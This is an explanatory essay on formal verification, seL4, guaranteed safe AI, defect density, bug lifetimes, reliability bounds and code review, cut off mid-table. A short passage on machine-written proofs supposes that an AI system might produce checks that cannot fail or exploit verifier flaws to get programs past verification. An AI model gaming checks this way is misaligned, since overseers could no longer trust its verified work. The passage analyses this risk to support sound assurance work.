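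Suppose the laboratory let a neural network control its door. To admit someone, the network would have to submit a proof, built from the written rules and the current lists, that the person was cleared and not suspended. A short program would check the proof and open the door only if every step was valid. Nobody would need to know how the network found the proof. An auditor would read the rules and the checker, so those are the parts that need to be explicit.

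*Guaranteed safe AI* is the name that David Dalrymple and others gave to a family of such approaches in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They require three parts:

- a world model, which describes how the AI's surroundings behave and covers every effect of its actions that bears on safety
- a safety specification, which states what must or must not happen in that world
- a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes

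The guarantee can be a proof, or a reliable upper bound on the probability that the AI violates the specification. The world model doesn't have to be complete, because the right level of detail depends on the specification and where people use the system. A model for the laboratory's door needs to include the lists and the lock but not the weather.

### A proof about five lines

Suppose the laboratory records the time of every exit, in minutes since midnight, and a guard wants the time of the last one:

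```
def last_exit(times):
    latest = times[0]
    for t in times:
        if t > latest: latest = t
    return latest
```

The specification requires that the result be one of the recorded times and that no recorded time be later than it. The proof also assumes that the list has at least one entry.

A tester would try a few lists, but a proof can cover every list by using an invariant, a statement that stays true each time the loop repeats. Here the invariant is that `latest` is one of the recorded times and that no time examined so far is later than it.

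Before the loop starts, `latest` is the first recorded time and the function has examined nothing, so the invariant holds. Suppose it still holds when the loop reaches the next time, `t`. If `t` is later than `latest`, the function replaces `latest` with `t`, which is a recorded time and is later than everything examined before it. If `t` is not later, `latest` stays the same. The invariant holds either way. The list is finite, so the loop ends after examining every entry, and the invariant is then the same as the specification.

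This argument covers all of the infinitely many possible lists except the empty one. It doesn't depend on neighbouring inputs giving similar results, so it avoids the problem Parnas raised about testing discrete systems.

The proof can still be useless to the guard. If nobody leaves one day, the list is empty and the function crashes. If the specification had contained only the clause about later times, a function that always returned 1,440 would pass, because no time of day is later than midnight. And if the last person leaves through a window and is not on the list, the function returns the wrong time even though the proof is sound. Larger verified systems fail in the same ways.

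### A kernel and its theorem

An operating system's kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so one fault in it can leave everything else on the machine unprotected. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a kernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. It is a microkernel, meaning that its designers moved as much as they could into ordinary programs outside it, but it is still more than 17 times as long as the longest programs whose proofs Parnas had seen.

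The team wrote the kernel three times, in increasing detail. The abstract specification describes what each operation does but not how. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C program is the version that runs. For example, a kernel has to decide which program runs next. In the abstract specification, it may pick any ready program, or none. In the executable specification, it picks the ready program with the highest priority, and programs of equal priority take turns. The C code does this with linked queues.

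The theorem is that the C program *refines* the abstract specification, meaning that the specification allows everything the program can do. To prove this, the team matched states of the program with states of the specification, then showed that whenever the program takes a step from a matched state, the specification allows a step after which the two states match again. The program therefore stays within the specification however long it runs.

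Klein and his colleagues made no assumptions about the programs that run on top of the kernel, beyond the limits the hardware sets on them. Their model lets such a program do anything to the memory it can reach, so the theorem covers buggy and malicious programs too. If the theorem's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, never gets stuck in a loop while handling a request, and never lets an attacker take over by sending it badly formed data. The team claims it can "predict precisely how the kernel will behave in every possible situation".

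The team spent most of its effort on invariants and proved more than 150 of them. Some state that particular chains of references contain no loops, and the laboratory's door needed an invariant of this kind. Its programmer could have tried to prove that no visitor's chain of hosts ever leads back to that visitor. The proof would have failed at the sign-in operation, because it lets Cara sign in Ben, and the programmer would have found the problem before that Friday.

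Proving invariants takes a lot of work because any part of the program might break them. A programmer who adds one has to show that every operation preserves it, including operations that don't obviously concern it.

### What the proof cost, and what it found

Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, including nine for general tools that other projects could reuse. It came to 200,000 lines, or about 23 for every line of C. Klein and his colleagues estimated that a second kernel and its proof, built with the same methods, would take a total of eight person-years, twice the estimated effort of writing such a kernel in the ordinary way.

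Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, put the cost of verifying their microkernel at $362 per line of code, and the cost of doing a similar project again at $127 per line. At the lower rate, verifying the Linux kernel's 32.4 million lines of code would cost about $4 billion. The actual cost would probably be much higher, because a bigger program has more operations that could break each invariant.

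The team also designed the kernel to make the proof feasible. The kernel runs on one processor and mostly handles device interruptions only at chosen points. The programmers gave up several ordinary C features, including jumps to arbitrary places in a function. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can settle questions about behavior for every possible program, but the team needed a proof for only one program and could rewrite the awkward parts. A proof of someone else's thirty-year-old code would be much harder, although that code is just as explicit.

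The search for a proof uncovered many defects. While proving that the executable specification matched the abstract one, the team made about 500 changes to the two, roughly half of them to fix bugs. The proof next uncovered 144 defects in the C program, in addition to 16 already found through student projects and work on a version for another type of processor. The 144 were mostly typing errors, misreadings of the specification and places the programmers had forgotten to update. None was a flaw in an algorithm, but many could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

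People using or adapting the kernel found the 16 defects without searching systematically, so this isn't a fair comparison between testing and proof. A determined fuzzing campaign might have found many of the 144. The stronger evidence for proof is that the team no longer had to fix implementation bugs in the verified code afterwards.

Changes to the kernel could still take a lot of work to re-verify, although small local improvements took little. When the team added a new way for a program to reply to a message, it changed less than 5% of the code but spent about a person-year repairing the proof, or 17% of the original effort. The change broke assumptions that other parts relied on, which is the problem Parnas described. The team had to find all of those places to repair the proof, so it found them before users did.

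### Conditions apply

When Klein and colleagues presented the kernel in a talk, an opening slide read "0 bugs", with an asterisk and the note "conditions apply". The conditions in 2009 were that the C compiler, assembly code, hardware and cache-management code all worked correctly. The proof also covered only 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C, because the team left out the 1,200 lines that start it up.

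By 2014 the team had removed the assumption about the compiler for most of the verified code. They used an automatic tool to compare the compiler's machine instructions with the C program. This worked when the compiler optimised the code lightly, but with the heavier optimisation that the team normally used, the tool matched 214 of 266 functions. The other assumptions remained. According to Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel*, the proofs now extend to more types of processor and to some of the programs that run on top of the kernel.

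These assumptions can fail. When the team compiled the kernel with CompCert, a compiler that is itself verified, the verified kernel crashed because the instructions for assembling the finished program relied on the previous compiler's behavior. On one development board, the hardware often sent interrupts that were impossible according to the formal model.

The team later tried to prove that the kernel could keep programs from passing information to each other without permission. They found many routes by which information could leak, some of which surprised people who had worked on the kernel for years. The specification allowed these leaks, so they were not defects in the code. The team changed how the kernel shares out time between programs, and worked out how to configure a system to close the other routes.

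The claim of precise prediction therefore needs qualifying. The theorem lets an auditor rely on the specification to understand the kernel, but the specification is 4,900 lines long and the auditor still has to think of the right questions. Once somebody has a question, the proof greatly reduces the work of answering it. For example, showing that a program cannot alter data without permission took 7.4 person-months, about a tenth of what the team estimated for a proof directly on the C code.

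### Where verified systems failed

Compilers provide a good comparison because people have tested CompCert and ordinary compilers with the same tool. Yang, Chen and colleagues describe it in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They wrote a program that generates random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers, and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

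Six of CompCert's wrong-code errors were in its unverified front end, the part that first reads the C program. One made the compiler treat −1 as larger than 1 in a comparison. Two more came from CompCert's formal description of a PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number that fits into one instruction. The proof was sound, but it applied to a processor without that limit. The next tool in the chain rejected the oversized numbers, so no faulty program resulted.

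In the other compilers, the testers also found many errors in the middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster. They found none there in CompCert after about six years of processor time. This result is impressive, though it doesn't cover all of C, because the test programs used no floating-point arithmetic or recursion, among other things.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs one service on several computers, which have to stay consistent even when messages are lost or a machine crashes. The team found 16 bugs in more than eight months of reading and testing.

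Eleven of the bugs were in the thin layer that connects the proven code to the network and the disk, or arose from that layer's assumptions. Verdi's connecting code assumed that each request would arrive in one piece, so a request that arrived in two could crash the server. It also erased its old saved state before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps destroyed data. Another crash occurred in code that Verdi's tools had generated from verified code. If a recovering machine was more than 500,000 requests behind, the machine sending it the missing entries ran out of a kind of working memory that the proof did not model.

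Three bugs were in the verification tools, and two could make IronFleet's tools accept incorrect programs. The last two bugs were in specifications. A client that gets no answer sends its request again, and the server should not carry out the request twice. IronFleet's server handled this correctly, but the specification did not require it to. Fonseca's team changed seven lines so that the server stopped discarding duplicates, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this and did not regard it as part of the property they were proving. In Chapar, a check meant to establish that a photo had arrived instead tested a value the program had already checked, so it could never fail.

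The researchers found no mistakes in the protocols that keep the machines consistent, which are the most difficult part of such systems and the part with proofs. Unverified systems had many known protocol bugs. Derek Jones (2017) objects in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a system safety mailing list, that this is the wrong comparison. He wants to know which technique gives the most reliable software for the same resources. His objection is fair, and it applies to seL4 too, since nobody knows what the team would have found by spending 20 person-years on tests and code review.

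Knowing where the failures occurred is as useful to an auditor as knowing how many there were. The specifications, the auxiliary tools, and the code that joins the proven parts of the three systems to everything else typically came to a few hundred lines, which take much less time to read and test than a whole system.

### "This model is true of the world"

The guarantee in guaranteed safe AI has the form "if the world behaves like this model, the AI will not violate this specification". A verifier can check that the AI meets the specification within the model, but it cannot check that the world behaves like the model, because the world is not a set of statements. Adding "this model is true of the world" to the specification would not help, because, as in Wentworth's point about labels, someone would still have to compare that statement with the world.

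Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that formal verification works by deduction from fully specified rules, and that the real world can rarely be described that way. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete sets of symbolic rules. Even if they did, he doubts that people could gather accurate enough data about the starting conditions to derive strong guarantees. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues similarly in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Proving that a system won't cause certain biological harms would require a model of biology that he puts about a thousand years beyond current knowledge. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), says that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories.

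Defenders of provable safety have several replies. Tegmark thinks that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough to set limits on what can happen in them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple and others, calls for models that err on the side of caution where feasible, by allowing for more possibilities than will really occur. Other defenders grant that engineers' slow adoption of formal methods is some evidence of serious obstacles. But they think past experience is a poor guide, because they expect adversaries to become much more powerful and AI systems to become much better at mathematics in the coming years.

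The kernel shows that a cautious model can work. Klein's team did not need to know what programs people would run, because they allowed for all of them. They also had good reason to trust their model of the processor, since other researchers had extensively compared it with real hardware. That comparison did not prove the model correct, but it tested one small, well-defined claim about a device that engineers had built to match a description.

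Caution limits an AI much more in areas where nobody wrote a specification first. Suppose an AI designs medicines, and its world model treats any new molecule as possibly lethal unless known biology rules that out. The guarantee would be trustworthy, but the AI could hardly recommend anything new. A less cautious model would permit useful medicines but might be wrong about the safety of one. I think the two camps mainly disagree about how much of the danger from AI comes through things people built to a specification, such as locks, chips and computer networks, rather than through bodies and societies.

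### When machines write the proofs

The effort that seL4's proof required may soon matter less, because language models can now write proofs for proof-checking programs, and a checker applies the same rules whether a person or a model wrote the proof. Early in 2025, supporters of provable safety expected AI to soon make it routine to write verified software and to translate ordinary requirements into logic. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to build verified software but does not consider it a substitute for AI safety work.

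Of the 20 person-years that seL4's proof took, 11 went into proofs specific to that kernel, and machines could do much of this work. The abstract specification took only four person-months to write, but people would still have to judge whether it described the right behaviour. At 200 lines an hour, someone could read the specification's 4,900 lines in about 25 hours, although people probably read logic more slowly than code. If specifications grew in proportion to code, a million-line program would need a specification of more than 500,000 lines, too long for anyone to keep in mind.

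An auditor can avoid this by proving a narrower property. "The program never reads memory it doesn't own" is a short specification for a program of any length. Proving it rules out a large class of vulnerabilities but doesn't establish that the program works as intended.

Machine-written proofs also make it more important that the specification and the checking tools are correct. If one AI system writes the program, the specification and the proof, it may produce a check that cannot fail, like the one in Chapar, and nobody may notice. An AI trained to get programs past a verifier might also learn to use flaws like those in IronFleet's tools. Fonseca's team built a partial remedy, a tool that disables pieces of a verified program. If the altered program still passes, the specification probably has a gap.

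A convincing demonstration would be a machine-written proof for a program of several hundred thousand lines, with a published cost and a specification that outsiders had attacked in this way. To answer Jones's question, another team should spend the same money testing and reviewing a comparable program, and a third should look for bugs in both. Even if proof clearly did better, that would not settle the argument about guaranteed safe AI. For that, somebody would have to model something no engineer designed, such as how cells respond to new molecules, and show that the model's stated bounds hold in experiments its makers had not seen.

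## How many defects remain in code that people have read

Most large programs have not been proved correct, but their owners have records of the errors people found in them. Researchers have used such records to calculate defect densities since the early 1970s. These figures are the most direct evidence of how many errors get past people who can read every line, though they are hard to interpret because they include only the errors that somebody noticed.

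The defect density of the laboratory's eight-line door function rose from zero to 250 per thousand lines without any change to the code. It was zero when the lock was installed. It rose to 125 when Cara got in after Ana's suspension and the laboratory decided that this was an error, and to 250 when the circle of hosts jammed the lock.

### What goes into a density figure

Defect density is the number of errors divided by the number of lines of code, but whoever calculates it has to choose which errors to count, over what period, and which lines to include.

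The earliest well-known figure, about 23 defects per thousand lines of code, comes from a 1971 paper by Akiyama on one system of nine modules. *A Software Physics Analysis of Akiyama's Debugging Data* (Funami and Halstead, 1975) analyzes the same data, which record bugs that programmers found while they were still getting the system to run. The figure therefore measures how often programmers made errors, not how many errors remained when they finished.

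Shah, Morisio and Torchiano (2012), in *An Overview of Software Defect Density*, selected 19 papers covering 109 projects from 3,774 search results. They counted only defects found after release. The projects averaged 7.47 defects per thousand lines of code, with a median of 4.3 and a range from 0.05 to almost 50. Shah (2014), in *Empirical Characterization of Software Quality*, adds that the team had to calculate nearly half of these densities from reported defects and sizes, and that the papers rarely explained how lines were counted or what qualified as a defect. The line-counting method matters because dividing by every line in the Linux kernel, instead of only the lines of code, would cut its density by a quarter.

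The period over which defects are counted matters even more. Lucene, a text-search library, had 53,000 lines and 54 known defects in its January 2008 release, or 1.0 per thousand lines. By October 2012 it had grown to 135,000 lines, and the defects reported since 2008 came to 10.8 per thousand lines. Shah says such a rise could mean that the code got worse or that the measure is unreliable. The second seems more likely, because the total of reported defects can only go up and presumably includes many that programmers had long since fixed.

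Shah, Morisio and Torchiano (2013), in *Software Defect Density variants*, also divided the new defects in each release by the lines it added, which gives extreme results. One Lucene release added 51 lines and had five defects, or 98 per KLOC, although some of the five were probably in older code.

Comparisons between projects have the same weakness. Alenezi and Abunadi (2015), in *Quality of Open Source Systems from Product Metrics Perspective*, calculated defect densities for eight open-source systems. The text editor jEdit had 12 bugs in 202,300 lines, or 0.06 per thousand lines. Xerces, a library that other programs use to read XML documents, had 1,596 in 141,200 lines, or 11.3 per thousand. Alenezi and Abunadi took low densities as a sign of good quality, but the data don't show how hard anyone had looked for bugs. Xerces also probably receives more unusual input than jEdit does, because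 it has to read other people's documents.

Larger projects had fewer defects per line in Shah and colleagues' sample, which seems to contradict the view that explicitness stops helping when a codebase is large. The 88 projects under 400,000 lines averaged 8.6 defects per thousand lines, the 15 with 400,000 to two million averaged 3.3, and the five largest averaged 0.38. They suggest that large projects have to take testing seriously while small ones often neglect it. That is plausible, but five projects are very few, and large codebases also contain a lot of code that hardly anyone runs. Errors in the parts of the Linux kernel that few computers load, for instance, tend to go unreported, but those lines still count toward the kernel's size. An auditor also has to worry about the total number of defects, and at 0.38 per thousand lines, ten million lines have 3,800 known defects.

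Automatic scans avoid the problem of uneven use, since a static analysis tool examines every line whether or not anybody runs it. Coverity scanned 118 open-source projects, with 68 million lines in total, for its 2012 report. According to InfoQ (2013), the yearly average in these reports had ranged from a low of 0.25 defects per KLOC in 2009 to a high of 0.81 in 2010. Code quality is very unlikely to have fallen that much in a year, and InfoQ attributes some of the movement to new checks in the tool. The tool also looks only for general faults, such as corrupted memory or endless loops, so it would not flag Cara's visit.

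### The best teams, and programs nobody uses

Money and talent reduce defects less than one might hope. Hatton (1997) cites data showing that software from NASA's Goddard centre averaged five to six faults per thousand lines of code.

The program that flew the Space Shuttle is the standard example of what extreme care can achieve. In a 1996 magazine article about the group that wrote it, the journalist Charles Fishman reported that the three latest versions, each about 420,000 lines long, each had one known error. That is about 0.0024 per KLOC, or less than a two-thousandth of the Goddard average. The group deserves its reputation, but shuttles flew only a few missions a year, so errors had far fewer hours of use in which to appear than they do in an ordinary office program.

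The number of defects reported in a program can depend on how much people use it. O'Beirne (2008), in *Facing the Facts*, retells a story about a Hewlett-Packard system with no reported defects. People there first took it for an example of "zero defects", then discovered that no one was using it. O'Beirne also cites two rules from the software researcher Capers Jones. The number of defects that customers find rises with the number of users, and it falls as the number of defects in the program rises, because people stop using a program that keeps failing. If both rules hold, a very bad program and a very good one can have similar numbers of reported defects.

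An auditor therefore can't tell from a defect density how many defects remain. At best, it counts those already found through whatever use and scrutiny the program received. Estimating the rest requires other methods, such as comparing the defects found by two independent searches.

### How long defects stay hidden

Defect density also counts an error that lasted a week the same as one that lasted twenty years. Linux programmers keep a dated record of every change to the kernel, and someone who fixes a bug can add a tag naming the change that introduced it. *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20* (Qu, 2026) used these tags, going back to the start of the current record in April 2005, to work out the age of about 125,000 bugs.

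The average bug had lasted 2.1 years and the median about eight months. More than one in eight had lasted over five years, and 4.2% over ten. The oldest, a mistake that let the kernel write past the end of a block of memory, had been there for 20.7 years. The record goes back only about that far, so the mistake may well be older.

One of Qu's cases shows how an error can survive in readable code. The kernel counts how many of its parts are using each record of a network connection, and frees the record's memory when the count reaches zero. In August 2006, a programmer fixed a deadlock, in which parts of a program wait for each other forever. The fix removed a line that lowered the count. From then on, if the kernel had to pause at a record that it had already saved, it raised the count twice and lowered it once, so it never freed the record. Developers added the missing check, a single comparison,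 in August 2025. The one who wrote the repair had to run a particular test in a loop for about 20 minutes to make the error appear. Each of these lines is easy to read, but to see the error, a reader had to imagine the kernel pausing at a record that it had already saved.

Qu's dataset has limits, most of which the article acknowledges. Only about 28% of the changes that mention a fix carry the tag, and these are probably the better-understood bugs. Recent bugs also can't have long lifetimes yet. Qu allows for this by comparing the share found within a year, which rose from 0% of the bugs introduced in 2010 to 69% of those from 2022, and calls the change real progress. Some of it probably is, but the zero is hard to believe, because it would mean that Linux programmers introduced over a thousand bugs in 2010 and fixed none of them within twelve months. More likely, few of them used the tag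 then, so the dataset misses their quick fixes.

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) covers only vulnerabilities, 5,914 in 11 open-source projects. Most projects don't record which change introduced a vulnerability, so the researchers estimated the date from the project's history. When they tested this method on 1,171 vulnerabilities with a known origin, it was off by about four months on average. Vulnerabilities lasted four years on average. The average ranged from two years in the browser Chromium to almost nine in the network tool tcpdump, and was seven in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the traffic on the internet.

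The lifetimes followed an exponential distribution. Half of the vulnerabilities were gone within about three years, and each year programmers removed roughly a fifth of those that remained. This pattern held for lifetimes of up to about 14 years. A vulnerability's age therefore doesn't affect how much longer it is likely to last, and one that has survived for four years will last about four more on average.

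The two analyses disagree about whether some types of error take longer to find. Qu reports that race conditions, which appear only when two operations overlap in an unlucky way, took an average of 5.1 years to find, longer than any other type. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that differences between types mostly disappeared within individual projects. Qu covered all bugs and sorted them by keywords in programmers' messages, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

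Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues (2023), in *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, found that half of the vulnerabilities they studied went unfixed for more than a year, and that creating one took at least four separate changes on average. The vulnerability in the laboratory's directory of home addresses took two changes, each harmless when somebody read it.

All these lifetimes are underestimates in one respect, because they include only errors that somebody eventually found and fixed. A bug also remains dangerous after it is found, until it is repaired. *SoK* (2026) measures the time from a kernel bug's first crash under automatic fuzzing to its repair. The median was 35 days, 13% took more than a year, and the slowest took seven and a half years. Since 2019 the median has stayed at about three weeks, although the tools for finding bugs have kept improving.

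*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) gives reasons to be careful when interpreting an error's age. A twenty-year-old error may sit in code that no attacker can reach, and somebody may have known for years about an error that was new to the public. The lifetimes are good evidence that readable errors can go unrepaired for a long time, but poor evidence of how much harm the errors did.

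### From a count to a failure rate

Someone deciding whether to rely on a program wants to know how often it will fail. Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield worked out how to calculate a worst-case failure rate from a number of faults, and *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) describes their argument.

Suppose a program of a million lines still contains 0.5 defects per thousand lines, or 500 in all. This density has to be an estimate of the defects that remain, not a figure from a bug record. People have used the program for a total of T hours across all copies. Each defect causes failures at random, at its own rate of r per hour, and the programmers remove it as soon as it causes one.

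The chance that a particular defect has caused no failure in T hours, and so is still there, is exp(−rT). Its expected contribution to the failure rate from now on is r·exp(−rT), the rate multiplied by the chance that it has survived. With T at one million hours, the contributions look like this:

| Average time between failures from the defect | Chance that it is still there | Expected failures per billion hours |
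|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hours | practically none | practically none |
| 100,000 hours | 0.005% | 0.5 |
| 1 million hours | 37% | 368 |
| 10 million hours | 90% | 90 |
| 100 million hours | 99% | 10 |

Defects that cause frequent failures are almost certainly gone, and the very rare ones are almost certainly still there but do little harm. Defects with failure rates in between can contribute the most. The slope of a defect's expected contribution, r·exp(−rT), with respect to r is exp(−rT)·(1 − rT), which is zero when r = 1/T. The contribution there is 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718, and this is the maximum for any defect. So N defects contribute at most N/(eT).

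With 500 defects and a million hours, the bound is 500 / 2,718,282, or about 0.00018 failures an hour. At that rate, a single computer running the program continuously would fail about once in 5,400 hours, or every seven and a half months. An organization with 1,000 such computers would see a failure every five or six hours.

The derivation doesn't use the failure rate of any individual defect, which nobody knows. It also explains why programs with many defects can be quite dependable. The actual failure rate equals the bound only if each of the 500 defects causes a failure once per million hours, and in practice it should be a good deal lower.

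### Where the bound stops holding

The bound holds only if people keep using the program in the same way. The door's endless loop had a failure rate of zero until Cara signed in her own host, so no amount of earlier use would have revealed it. Attackers are an extreme case of changed use because they look for inputs that ordinary users never enter. A vulnerability that adds almost nothing to the bound can still be easy for an attacker to find and exploit.

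It also assumes that every repair works and affects nothing else. A repair introduced the 19-year-old error in the kernel. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) examines repairs to the Linux kernel that left a security problem behind. Most of these problems were found within 50 to 200 days, but a spelling mistake in one repair went unnoticed for 1,564 days and let the kernel leak data.

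Bishop and Bloomfield's theory allows for some of this. If it takes an average of d failures before a defect is fixed, the bound becomes Nd/(eT). If only one failure in four led to a repair that worked, the program in the example could fail about once every 1,360 hours. This correction covers repairs that don't work, but not those that add new defects.

Finally, somebody has to notice the failure and trace it to its cause. A crash is hard to miss, but a slightly wrong total on an invoice may pass for correct, and people may blame the effects of a slow memory leak on an old computer. Some errors also appear too rarely for anybody to see a pattern. Martyn (2021), writing from memory on a system safety mailing list, described faults that appeared only after tens of thousands of hours of use. He was answering Derek Jones, who had argued that defects per thousand lines of code are meaningless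 without data on how much people use the program.

### Rates too low to test

One failure in 5,400 hours is far too many for some systems. Airliner designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. With even one remaining defect, the bound reaches that level only after about 370 million hours of use, but a new aircraft has to be safe on its first flight with passengers.

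In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, explained why testing a finished program cannot establish that its failure rate is this low. If a program fails r times an hour on average, the chance of seeing no failure in T hours of testing is exp(−rT). A program that meets the airliner target of one failure in a billion hours has a 99.9% chance of running for a million hours without failing. A program a hundred times worse still has a 90% chance, so a million hours without a failure would hardly distinguish the two. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a billion, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand.

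Suppose we know only that a program has run for T hours without failing. Under the usual mathematical way of representing our ignorance of everything else, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is T/(T + t). By this formula, a program that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of running for a second year without failing, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so for another thousand years.

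Testers can claim more if they start with other evidence. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) gives an example in which the assessor starts out 90% sure that the software has no faults, and confidence approaches certainty as failure-free operation accumulates. The initial 90% can't come from the same testing, so it has to come from a proof, the record of the team that wrote the program, or people who have read the code. The lifetimes above are a reason to be modest about what reading can support.

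### Which failure, and where

yegor256, in *Defects Density*, quotes a warning that Norman Fenton and Martin Neil gave in 1999. They told researchers to be "very wary" of treating fault densities as failure rates, because the idea "does not stand up to empirical validation". The N/(eT) bound respects the warning, since it includes the hours of use and gives only a maximum.

Even an exact count of defects would predict only an average failure rate. A company that knows roughly how often its program will fail can hire enough support staff and keep spare machines. But someone approving the laboratory's door needs to know whether it will let in a stranger or trap somebody during a fire, and where in the program to look. Two programs with 500 defects each have the same bound, even if one has 500 misspelled menus and the other can lock people in. Severity ratings from past failures help a little,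 but they may miss the worst failure because it hasn't happened yet.

The bound does not depend on the code being readable. An engineer could apply it to a sealed machine, as long as every failure led to the removal of its cause. Explicitness matters to the bound mainly because it makes causes easier to find and remove. Even then, this process corrects each defect only after someone has encountered it in use.

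## What code reviewers find and what they miss

People read code to remove defects before anybody runs into them. The best-known figures on how well this works come from Fagan's 1976 paper *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, which described the formal inspections that IBM had begun to use. A formal inspection is a scheduled group reading in which everyone has a role. Fagan recommended four people: a moderator, preferably from another project, and the program's designer, coder and tester. Each studies the material alone, then they meet and one of them, usually the coder, explains every piece of logic while the team looks for errors. They record the errors without discussing solutions, and the moderator later checks that each one is fixed. If the repairs changed more than 5% of the material, the team reads all of it again.

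Fagan's most quoted numbers come from a COBOL program of 4,439 statements that two programmers wrote at the insurance company Aetna. Inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, and the programmers' own tests found another eight. The acceptance test and the first six months of use found none, so inspections caught 82% of the known errors. The work took 46.5 programmer-days, while the department's estimating program had predicted 62.

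The 82% combines inspections of the design, before any code existed, with inspections of the code. In a case from systems programming, the two kinds of inspection together found about two thirds of the errors, so each alone found less. The 82% is also a share of only the errors that surfaced within six months, and half of the Linux kernel bugs that Qu dated had lasted longer than about eight months.

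Most of the logic errors in the Aetna program were omissions, which are hard to find by reading because there is no faulty line to notice. Both defects in the laboratory's door were also omissions, since nobody had written a check for suspended hosts or for circles.

### From meetings to comments on a change

Few programmers hold inspection meetings now, partly because of the time they take. IfSQ's *Code Inspection Boosts Productivity* cites a study of 13 reviews at AT&T in which people found 90% of the defects while preparing and only about 10% at the meeting. Fagan had reported that preparation found far fewer errors than the meeting did. Thirteen reviews are too few to show which result is typical, but if the AT&T result is, companies lost little by giving up meetings.

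In modern review, the author uploads a change, a tool highlights the lines that differ, and colleagues comment when they have time. The Aetna team read a whole program, whereas a modern reviewer reads one change at a time, so people may review every change to a codebase without anyone ever reading all of it.

Reviewers also find fewer errors than they hope to. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird watched 17 people at Microsoft review code, sorted 570 review comments by subject, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Finding defects was the main reason people gave for reviewing, but only a small proportion of the comments concerned defects, and most of those were about small, low-level logic errors. Reviewers spent much of their effort working out what the change did and why.

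Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 388 defects from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews, counting anything the reviewers agreed was a flaw as a defect. Three quarters of the defects did not affect the program's visible behavior but made the code harder to understand or change, for example through poor names, missing comments or duplicated passages. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* classified more than 1,400 changes that came out of reviews in two projects and found almost the same ratio, 75 to 25.

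These findings matter to an auditor because changes that make code more readable can also prevent errors. A reviewer looking for malfunctions would have approved the change that added the laboratory's tenants to `staff`. A reviewer who asked for a new name, such as `may_enter`, would have been commenting on readability, but the new name would have kept the tenants out of the directory of home addresses. Mäntylä and Lassenius also cite an experiment in which programmers took 36% longer to fix errors in the more poorly structured of two systems that did the same job. Review therefore helps to keep code readable, which doesn't establish that the code is correct.

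### Does better review mean fewer defects later?

If reviewers catch many of the errors that matter, the parts of a program that get careful review should have fewer defects after release. McIntosh and others had linked the quality of review to later defects. Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) repeated that study in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, first on the same data from Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and then on Google's Chrome browser. For each directory of code, they counted the defects reported after a release. They then tried to explain the counts with measures of review, such as how many changes went in without discussion and how many reviewers worked faster than 200 lines an hour, along with ordinary measures such as the directory's size and its earlier defects.

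The review measures added almost nothing to the statistical model. It accounted for 62% of the variation in defects with them and 61% without them for one release of Qt, and 66% and 64% for the next. Which review measures seemed to matter changed from release to release and depended on which other measures the researchers left in. Krutauz and colleagues found a likely reason for the earlier link. Files with many past defects also tend to get changes that nobody discusses, and past defects predict future ones well.

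This doesn't show that review is useless, because Chrome's developers must review every change, so the data contain no large body of unreviewed code to compare with. In *Four Eyes Are Better Than Two*, Bavota and Russo (2015) cite research in which components with a high share of reviewed changes needed fewer fixes after release. The replication shows only that a record of long discussions and unhurried approvals gives an auditor weak evidence that a particular part of a codebase is sound.

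### Caught and missed in Chromium OS

Counts of review comments leave out the defects that reviewers miss. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021), by Paul, Turzo and Bosu, also covers missed defects. It studies Chromium OS, an open-source operating system of more than 41 million lines whose developers review every change.

The researchers used a case-control design, a method from medicine that starts with two groups with different outcomes and looks back for what distinguishes them. To find reviews that caught a security defect, they searched 404,878 reviews from 2011 to 2019 for comments containing any of 105 words related to security, which gave 7,572 comments. Two of the researchers read these and kept only those where the code looked vulnerable and its author had accepted the point, leaving 516 reviews. To find reviews that missed a defect, they took 239 security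 defects that developers had fixed later and traced the repaired lines back to the changes that had introduced the defects. This gave 374 reviews that had approved one of those changes.

It is tempting to divide 516 by the total of 890 and conclude that reviewers catch 58% of security defects. The researchers built the two groups separately, by different methods, so the ratio depends on how thoroughly they searched for each. The comparison between types of defect is more useful:

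| Type of defect | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
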